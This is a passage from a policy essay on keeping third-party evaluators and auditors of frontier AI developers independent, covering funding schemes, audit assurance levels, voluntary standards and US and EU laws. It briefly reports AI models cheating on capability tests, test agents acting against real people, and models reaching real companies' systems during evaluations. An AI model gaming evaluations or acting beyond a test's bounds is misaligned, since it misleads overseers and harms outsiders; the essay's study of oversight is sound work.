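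The evidence on financial auditors is more mixed. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and failed to stop one of the largest corporate frauds in history. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. But among companies in financial distress, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that the company might not survive. They thought auditors' fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations probably outweighed the fees.

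Who chooses the auditor may also matter. Lennox (2000) estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable audit reports more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to change auditors. This suggests that some companies successfully shopped for a better opinion.

AI evaluators, like financial auditors, have reputations to protect, but they don't face most of the other pressures that auditors do. Investors who lose money can sue an auditor that approved false accounts, but there is no equally well-established way to sue an evaluator whose three-day test missed a dangerous ability. The reassuring study of financial auditors is therefore weaker evidence about AI evaluators than it first appears.

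### A market with few developers and few evaluators

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could all measure the same pollutants, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and most of its evaluators are specialists. A random draw that sent SecureBio to test for hacking and Irregular to test for virology would be useless. The draw would have to be among evaluators with the right expertise, and in some fields only two or three groups may qualify. If one of them has a conflict of interest and another is busy, at most one is left and the choice can't be random.

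More money won't fix this quickly. Barnes said METR had been struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A fund could pay to train more people, but that would take years.

When there are few developers, each one matters more to an evaluator. An evaluator that loses one of its three clients may lose a third of its income and much of its access to unreleased models, a far greater loss than for an auditor with fifty clients. A specialist with few other potential clients will struggle to achieve the financial independence that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for.

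The scarcity of credible evaluators can also protect the best-known ones. Anthropic brought METR back after METR's harsh May review, perhaps partly because few other organisations could have given Anthropic's reports as much credibility. If the probability of renewal after an adverse finding were 0.90 instead of 0.50, the cost in the example would fall from 9F to F. A little-known evaluator would have much less protection.

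Back-checks are harder for AI than for pollution, but some are feasible. The developer could keep a copy of the exact checkpoint, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests. This would work for a virology benchmark, but less well for a judgement like METR's that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals, because two honest teams could disagree. For such judgements, the second team could at least write its opinion before seeing the first team's.

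Gujarat's audits were also compulsory. If a developer can withdraw after seeing which evaluator it has drawn, it can still avoid the strict ones. It would have to commit before the draw, by contract or because a law required it.

### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, in the same range as the average audit fees of large listed American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

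The fund would also set minimum standards for evaluators and rotate those that had worked with a single developer for too long. Evaluators could use a protected channel to report interference. These details matter because the cost of an adverse finding would still be 9F if the fund only passed on money to evaluators chosen by developers.

The most serious problem is that the fund would depend on the developers' goodwill. If contributions are voluntary, a developer can stop paying after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first money. The people who set up the fund would then have a reason to appoint managers the developers liked, and those managers would choose the evaluators.

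Pooling reduces this pressure. If five developers contribute equally and one leaves in anger, the fund loses a fifth of its income, whereas an evaluator paid directly by that developer would lose the entire contract. But pooling helps much less when a finding embarrasses the whole industry, because all five may want gentler evaluations next time.

A compulsory levy would be better. The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, set a precedent by making listed companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors. Governments could set the levy's rate for several years at a time, so that neither a developer nor a minister could easily cut the budget after an awkward report.

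### Assignment by a third party

Experts have told Reuters that they worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A fund, a regulator or another public body could choose instead. It would keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of test and draw one at random when a developer had a model ready.

Developers could reasonably object that they would have to show their most valuable secrets to an organisation they had not chosen and might not trust. A badly matched evaluator could also waste the little time available before a release. A developer can skip weeks of explaining how its systems work if it uses an evaluator it knows.

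These concerns justify checking evaluators' security and expertise before they join the list. They may also justify letting a developer object to a particular evaluator. The developer should have to give a specific reason, such as a recent security failure, and someone else should decide whether it is good enough. If a developer could reject one of three eligible evaluators without giving a reason, it could reject the same strict evaluator every time. That evaluator's chance of getting the contract could fall from one in three to zero, which would again give it a good reason to be lenient.

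The body that assigns evaluators can have its own biases. For instance, a government could remove an evaluator from the list for criticizing a domestic company it wants to protect. Publishing the list, the rules and the result of each draw would make this easier to notice. Having one body manage the list and another conduct the draw would also help.

Several American proposals would have governments license independent verification organisations to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still select and pay these organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the model, told CNBC that government oversight is needed because evaluators that depend on developers for revenue could otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". The threat of losing a licence would discourage the worst behaviour, but a developer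 could still choose the most lenient licensed organisation.

### Insurance instead of hired evaluators

As an alternative, AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance for harm their models might cause. The insurer would want an accurate assessment because it would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

For example, suppose an insurer provides $1 billion of cover, with a 2% chance each year of having to pay it all. Its expected payout is $20 million a year. If the developer persuades the insurer that the chance is only 0.5%, the insurer might charge $5 million and lose an average of $15 million a year. It should therefore be willing to spend heavily on evaluators who can find the mistake, and to hire them again if they do. An evaluator working for the developer has an incentive to miss the mistake, because the developer pays a lower premium when the insurer underestimates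 the risk.

Trout (2024) proposed a related scheme, in which developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. He recommended basing the fee on effective compute, which would be easy to calculate. But if compute were the only factor, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for runs of the same size. The scheme would need good evaluations before it could reward safety.

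The main objection is that insurers don't know how to price these risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a proper way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. A rule requiring insurance would act as a ban if no insurer would sell a policy.

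Part of this objection has a good answer. CSIS is mainly describing businesses that use AI, which are too numerous for insurers to inspect closely. An insurer could insist on access like METR's before covering a frontier developer. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that insurers sometimes pay for precautions that their customers neglect. For example, making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more than the owner does.

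Extreme losses are a harder problem. If a model could cause $500 billion of damage but the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $499 billion. Such disasters are also rare, so an insurer could underprice the risk for many years and look successful until the first claim. It might even prefer a lenient evaluator, since a low estimate of the risk would help it win customers.

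AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests covering larger losses with catastrophe bonds. Investors put money aside, receive regular payments from the developer and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Because the money is set aside in advance, the payout doesn't depend on the investors staying solvent. But somebody has to define the disaster beforehand, and investors would still need reliable evaluations to decide what payments to demand.

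Developers could also insure each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make each developer partly liable for its competitors' catastrophic failures, which would give them all a reason to monitor one another. Many of the largest American law firms are already insured by a company they own together. AI developers can judge each other's risks much better than an ordinary insurer can, but a developer would be especially reluctant to show its training methods to competitors. An outside evaluator would probably have to inspect each developer, with the others choosing the evaluator and paying most of the bill.

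## Independence rules and audit levels

A fund, regulator or insurer that hires evaluators needs to know which of them are independent and competent. Readers of an evaluation also need to know how thorough it was. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, mainly covers the terms on which evaluators work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of AVERI wrote with more than 40 co-authors, proposes four grades of audit to show how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

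### AEF-1

The Forum is a network of evaluation organisations, so evaluators wrote the AEF-1 rules for themselves. They planned to release them at the Forum's launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. The announced speakers included staff from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research organisation RAND.

AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues also cite it for the principle that evaluators should choose their own methods, such as what to measure and what counts as a pass, instead of only confirming the developer's tests. Evaluators must report limits on their access, and the guidance is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. For transparency, they must also state who they are, what they examined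 and what restrictions they faced on publishing.

The AEF-1 standard relies largely on disclosure. SecureBio disclosed under it that its test of GPT-6 Astra had been shorter than agreed, but the disclosure did not get SecureBio more time. The standard also does little about how developers choose evaluators, since a developer can pass over any evaluator that insists on following it. As Bak-Coleman has objected, donors' stakes in developers can also stay undisclosed.

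SecureBio's disclosure shows that at least one evaluator uses AEF-1. Sending a speaker to the launch did not commit the other organisations to following it.

Nobody appears to check whether assessments meet AEF-1. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors recommended that funders pay independent watchdogs to do this, which suggests that no one was doing it then. Without a check, some false disclosures would be hard to catch. If an evaluator had four days for an assessment but reported eight, only the evaluator and the developer would know, and the longer period would make both look better.

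### What counts as an audit

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both. Verification here means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. A developer's internal audit department doesn't count as a third party, even if it is separate from the product teams.

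By this definition, Apollo's test of Astra was not an audit, because it did not check OpenAI's practices against a standard.

The proposal has eight principles:

- Audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that develop between people and AI, such as emotional dependence.
- They should examine the whole company and not just one model.
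- Each audit should state its level of assurance.
- Access should be deep enough to convince outsiders and secure enough to reassure the developer.
- Findings should lapse when the facts behind them change.
- Auditors should be independent experts.
- The process should be rigorous enough for another auditor to repeat, while leaving auditors free to choose methods and follow up surprises.
- The report should clearly set out its scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

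Examining the whole company matters because an audit can be accurate about one system and still mislead people about the developer. The auditor may have seen the safest model while the company was using a riskier one internally. The developer may relax a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software combines many of its answers. Or the public product may be well protected while the model's weights are not, so a thief could run the model without the product's safeguards.

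To keep findings current, the proposal sets the timing of checks by how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would track changes in the product's settings. A certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covered, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if the model or safeguards changed significantly.

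Developers could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor would document their comments and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. This would have helped readers of the Hugging Face investigation, who know that OpenAI's comments changed the report's emphasis and tone but don't know what OpenAI asked for.

### Shares, jobs and fees

The lead auditor may not directly own equity in the company under audit and must disclose indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the team may own shares but must disclose them. Brundage and colleagues chose this compromise because so many frontier AI experts hold equity that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Former employees of private companies also can't easily sell their shares at short notice.

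Suppose an engineer left OpenAI last year and still owns shares in it. She could not lead an audit of OpenAI, but she could run its virology tests if she disclosed the shares. The ban would not stop her from leading an audit of Anthropic, even though a damning report might help OpenAI and raise the value of her shares. She should at least have to disclose the shares in that case too.

The proposal also calls for a cooling-off period when people move between developers and auditors, in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work as subcontractors. This creates a risk that a subcontractor does all the work while the lead auditor is in charge in name only. To guard against this, the proposal suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

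Audit firms would have to keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid depending heavily on any one client. In other fields, the usual limit on fees from one client is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. An AI auditor with equally large clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, so it would have to work for almost every leading developer or find clients elsewhere. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty and suggest AI may need a higher limit. That would be practical but would allow more of the dependence the limit is meant to prevent.

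They agree that banning payment for favourable results is not enough, and wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that make auditors less dependent on developers. But in the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn, the developers still chose their evaluators.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion. At higher levels, the auditor accepts fewer of the company's claims without checking them.

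| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with its reasoning visible and filters on or off; some internal information; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
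| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power and decisions; staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
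| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections of hardware and facilities at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model without safeguards. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's account of what it has trained. At AAL-2, the auditor checks samples of the company's records, which may not include the secret run. At AAL-3, the auditor can compare the computing power the company has with the amount its declared projects used, and ask where the rest went. A determined developer could still falsify those measurements. At AAL-4, the auditor also tests the hardware for tampering and offers rewards to employees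 who report computing power the company has not declared.

The independence rules also get stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts, and AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client. AAL-3 is the first level that requires the money to come from someone other than the developer. AAL-3 was not yet achievable in January 2026, so a developer could choose and pay its auditor and still get the highest achievable level.

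The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One possible definition of "most advanced" is having produced, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best of its time.

### Grading METR's first review of Anthropic

*Frontier AI Auditing* classifies METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so the classification is worth checking against the AAL-1 criteria.

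The review took about two months, which fits AAL-1. METR read the unredacted report and an internal review, and collected written answers to its checklist of assumptions. It interviewed only one employee before publication. METR relied heavily on what Anthropic told it, as auditors do at this level. By asking follow-up questions, however, it found that one answer about the model's training was wrong.

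METR's review was weakest on testing. An AAL-1 auditor would typically run its own private tests on several versions of the model, whereas METR mostly assessed Anthropic's evidence and argument. An AAL-1 grade therefore fairly reflects METR's examination of the company but overstates how thoroughly it examined the model. The review clearly falls short of AAL-2, which would have required METR to gather most of the evidence directly.

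METR's investigation of Anthropic's research pace in autumn 2026 came much closer to AAL-2, because METR interviewed many more people and saw the company's internal records. To reach AAL-2, METR would also have had to repeat a sample of Anthropic's own tests and confirm that the models it examined were the ones in use. Even then, the grade would apply only to research pace and not, for example, to Anthropic's defences against biological misuse.

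### OpenAI's playbook and the governments' guide

Two other documents from 2026 contain useful advice for outside evaluators on how to test models but, unlike AEF-1, barely cover independence.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state what claim a test supports. A test might estimate the most a model can do, compare models under equal conditions, or measure how well safeguards resist attack. Each purpose needs a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Evaluators should also report how much text they let a model use, because performance on simulated network attacks rose by up to 59% when UK AISI allowed a model ten times as much.

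The playbook lists several things that can distort a score, such as refusals, faulty questions, cheating and answers the model saw in training. For example, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR stopped counting successes the model achieved by cheating.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It is a guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can score, and it mostly covers what models can do. One rule is to keep the questions used for adjusting a test separate from those used for the final score. Otherwise an evaluator could adjust the prompts until the model happened to do well on the scored questions. As a starting point,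 the guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final score.

| | AEF-1 | OpenAI's playbook | NAAIMES's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Must not depend on the findings | Not covered | Not covered |
| Scope | Evaluators choose their methods and report what they examined | Evaluators state the claim they are testing; OpenAI also asks for a baseline run with its own Codex software | Evaluators define the purpose and choose suitable existing tests |
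| Publication | Evaluators disclose restrictions | Covers what a report should contain, but not who approves it | Covers record-keeping, but not the right to publish |
| Conflicts | Evaluators disclose them, including financial dependence | Not covered | Not covered |

OpenAI's rules on payment and publication are in its 2025 post on external testing and the contract excerpts published with it. An evaluator could follow every recommendation in the playbook and still need OpenAI's permission to publish. AEF-1 would at least require the evaluator to tell readers about that restriction.

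This omission could carry over into national and international standards, which OpenAI wants the playbook to inform. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats the company's view that assessments should disclose the system and its tools, the testing methods, the resources and the validity checks, but it doesn't list the fee or the right to approve the report. A government that copied the list would get better tests, but the evaluators would still have the same conflicts of interest.

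The network has done better elsewhere. The Canadian guidance in the same series asks evaluators to report potential conflicts of interest.

A developer's advice on methods can also affect independence. OpenAI's request that evaluators include at least a Codex run is reasonable, since many customers use Codex and a poor harness can hide what a model can do. Evaluators can add harnesses of their own, but if they have time for only one, OpenAI will in effect have chosen it.

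NAAIMES advises evaluators to check early that their results broadly match the developer's scores or other published scores, and to investigate large differences. This is a good way to discover that they were given a faulty copy of the model. However, an evaluator that looks for mistakes only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to miss mistakes that favour the developer. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey had a similar flaw. The guide's glossary includes a partial remedy, preregistration, in which evaluators write down their plan before testing.

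Neither document helps much with tests of whether a model will deceive or disobey people, because OpenAI leaves them to later work and the network excludes them. Apollo's caveat about Astra concerned this kind of test.

### Who checks the evaluator?

Independent evaluators can still do careless or even dangerous work. AISI takes no fees from developers, but agents in its July 2026 tests acted against real people. Models also reached real companies' systems in 2026 during tests run with the firm Irregular. Disclosing who paid for those tests would not have contained the models.

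Evaluators also have to protect what developers give them. METR's two security incidents in 2026 apparently exposed nothing sensitive, but a serious breach could be very damaging, since METR has held confidential material from four competing developers.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that contracts could restrict copies taken off site and set rules for storing and deleting evaluators' notes. But a developer with too much control over those notes could weaken the evaluator's independence or make people doubt it. One suggested option is escrow, in which a third party keeps the material, so that an evaluator could later prove what it had found without leaving the only copy with the developer.

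Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to establish auditors' competence. Auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialties such as biosecurity or information security. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. The programme should also test whether an evaluator can contain a dangerous model, since a model that escapes from a good hacking test can do damage.

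Accreditation shows that an auditor was once qualified, and a state register would show only who the auditors are. To check the auditors' work, the proposal calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed American companies. It would be a nonprofit that could inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. The most useful check might be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

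To keep this body independent, the proposal would fund it from several sources, let more than one government appoint and remove board members, and reserve a significant share of board seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. These protections are sensible, but the voluntary watchdogs that would come first have a weaker design because AI companies are among their suggested funders.

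AVERI has a version of this problem. Its funding includes donations from employees of AI companies, which METR's rules would not allow. Because AVERI works on standards for audits, any bias could affect many audits instead of one. If it recommended letting more auditors own shares, for instance, readers would want to know how much of its money came from shareholders. The donors may just want better audits, and they may know better than most people why their employers need them.

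Several of the proposal's other authors work for organisations, including Apollo, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, that could gain business or influence if audits became normal. The paper lists every author's affiliation, so readers can take this into account.

Most of the concrete rules cover money and jobs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* also addresses political and ideological conflicts. These are harder to regulate because an auditor can't give up a strong belief that a company is reckless, or that worries about AI are exaggerated, as easily as it can sell shares. Having auditors with different views check each other's work would probably help more than asking them to declare their opinions.

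### Too few auditors

The most immediate practical objection is that few people can do this work. An audit of a frontier developer may need experts in AI, biology, hacking and corporate governance, and even the well-funded METR has struggled to hire. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* adds that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, and that most of the field is in well-resourced places.

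Brundage and colleagues reply that one organisation does not need every skill. A lead auditor could hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, and large professional services firms could work with small AI evaluators. They also want to train graduate students and other academics, who often have the technical skills and could benefit from the extra income.

Academics could probably help test models quite soon. They would find it harder to judge whether a safety team had really been able to delay a launch, because that requires experience of how companies work. Many will also want jobs at developers later, which could make them reluctant to criticize the companies they audit.

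The paper also warns against requiring more audits than auditors can carry out properly, because that encourages them to cut corners. If a law required ten audits a year and there were only enough good auditors for four, the other six would probably be done by anyone willing to sign off on them. The paper calls for regular public estimates of how much auditing the field can handle.

Legal risk could make the shortage worse. A developer might sue over a report that hurt its share price, so a small auditor might avoid the most dangerous systems. The proposed remedy is a "safe harbour", which would give limited legal protection to auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. The September 2026 letter from researchers also asked for protection from retaliation. Any protection would have to leave someone liable if both the developer and the auditor had been careless.

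### Levels that nobody can reach yet

The authors accepted that AAL-4 was infeasible in January 2026 and that AAL-3 was at least very difficult. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The hardest part of an audit is showing that nothing is missing. An auditor can examine every document it receives and never learn that someone carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Some auditing tools are also still at an early stage. For example, one system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests has been trialled with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small models not in commercial use.

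Brundage and colleagues answer that defining the higher levels now gives researchers a goal, and that the lower levels are useful in the meantime. They want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research and pilot audits. Starting with the lower levels is reasonable, because AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch honest mistakes and carelessness, which have caused several of the known failures. For example, Anthropic apparently did not know about the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters, so an auditor looking for it would not have faced a cover-up.

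The audit levels available now are least reliable when the developer's conflict of interest is most serious. A developer that wants to hide a dangerous result can probably pass an AAL-1 audit and may pass an AAL-2 audit, so it could receive the same grade as an honest developer.

### False comfort from certificates

People may stop asking questions once a company has been certified. Arthur Andersen's approval made Enron's accounts look trustworthy, and the public still often assumes that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, which auditors don't promise. People could easily misread "AAL-2" in the same way, because it sounds like a safety rating. The level refers to confidence in the audit's conclusions, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards were very poor.

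The AAL proposal's main protection is a requirement that every report state its level, scope, exclusions and reservations. Certificates would also lapse when important facts change, and an oversight body would punish bad audits. These measures should help careful readers, but many customers will see only a logo or a line in a sales brochure, so the short version matters most. "An auditor found no major problems in three weeks, relying largely on the company's information" would be much harder to misread than "AAL-1 certified".

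Under the proposal, developers can fix problems before the results come out. This is good for safety, but published audits will tend to be favourable as a result, which could add to the false comfort. The developer's board and executives would receive the full report. The developer could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

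If an auditor finds six serious problems and the developer fixes five before publication, a summary that mentions only the remaining one could accurately describe the company's current safeguards, but it would hide how badly the company's own checks had failed. METR avoided this in May 2026 by publishing its original criticisms alongside the updated review. An audit standard could require auditors to publish both, except for details that would help an attacker.

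## Laws that require outside audits

Unlike a voluntary standard such as AEF-1, a law can require an audit that a developer would rather avoid. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but California and New York mainly require developers to report what they have done. In all of these places, developers normally choose their own evaluators.

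### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety. It presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, so a developer could do all the testing itself.

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, in addition to their own tests. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

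A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, which roughly means that it poses no more of the risk in question than a model already found acceptable. This exception makes sense for a smaller or slightly updated version of an existing model. But the developer makes the comparison, so an error in its own tests could lead it to skip the outside evaluation that might have caught the error.

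A developer can also proceed without outside evaluators if it looked early for qualified ones and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Searches could often fail, because some fields have so few qualified groups. A developer could also claim this exception after offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

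The Act gives the Commission's AI Office more power over evaluators than any of the American laws below gives a state. If a developer's documents do not establish whether it complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer would not choose those experts. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

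Developers send their full model reports to the AI Office but publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. It is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will treat developers that rely on the exceptions.

### California's reporting law

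The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, which they can do in a system card.

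SB 53 does not require audits, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider was involved, or by naming an evaluator without disclosing the fee, the length of the test or who approved the text. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card without stating who had paid for the outside alignment tests.

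However, SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a developer's framework promises an outside test before each major release, the developer can be fined up to $1 million for skipping it. The developer can remove the promise, but must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. These rules discourage developers from quietly breaking promises, but also give them a reason to make vague ones.

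### How New York lost its audit duty

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as introduced in March 2025, would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors to verify compliance, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Lawmakers must have dropped the audit duty before they passed the bill in June 2025, although Cooley attributes its removal to a 2026 amendment. The version they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no audit duty. The governor signed that version, and the 2026 amendment, also published by the New York State Senate, identifies it by bill number as the one it replaces.

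The amendment did weaken the Act in other ways. It removed the 2025 version's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its requirement that developers keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Losing the record-keeping rule matters for outside evaluation because an auditor can't repeat a test if the developer has not kept the prompts and settings.

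New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law. It applies to developers of the same size and requires them to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 the Act's Senate sponsor introduced a separate bill on third-party verification, which Smith Moses (2026) lists as referred to committee.

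### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

Illinois started from the same template and added an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. The Senate had passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

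Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers that meet the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as in California. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the results.

The audit covers compliance with an entire section of the Act, including whether the developer has followed its own published framework and whether its reports on new models meet the legal requirements. The same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit should also cover claims in system cards. For example, if a card said that outside tests had confirmed a model's safety when the evaluator had called its test inconclusive, an auditor with the evaluator's original report could identify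 this as a violation. However, the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect most honest mistakes.

A compliance audit doesn't establish that a developer's rules are good enough. For example, a framework might call for stronger safeguards only once a model can design a new virus without any human help. If the model can do nearly all the work, the developer could follow its framework without adding those safeguards, and the auditor could report full compliance. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026 was largely about whether the evidence supported the conclusion, which an Illinois auditor might never have to assess.

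The Act prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but does not define "financial interest". The term seems clearly to cover an audit firm's shares in the developer, and less clearly free model credits or business arrangements such as Accenture's promotion of Anthropic's tools. Individual members of the audit team may have conflicts of interest, but the audit report must disclose them. The Act sets no cooling-off period for former employees and no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

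Auditors also need experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists, which would help with the shortage of auditors. The Act does not require auditors to have a licence or a public body to approve the developer's choice of auditor.

One of the Act's strengths is the access it gives auditors, who must get everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding later. The Act does not require a minimum audit length or a particular level of assurance.

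The auditor's report has to describe any material violations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain what information the auditor reviewed. It must list everyone involved, and the lead auditor has to sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer can't suppress an unfavourable report altogether, as OpenAI and Anthropic could under some of their earlier agreements with METR.

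But the developer makes the redactions, and can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. METR can object publicly to redactions under its agreement with Anthropic, but the Act gives auditors no such right. Even the state may see only a redacted version, because the clause giving the attorney general access allows the same redactions. Another clause, however, refers to unredacted reports in the state's possession, so lawmakers may have expected officials to obtain some. The version of the RAISE Act that New York first signed was stricter, because it let state officials ask for a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

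Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit at about the same amount. A developer that cared only about money might therefore see little difference between paying for a thorough first audit and paying the fine for skipping it. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the fine.

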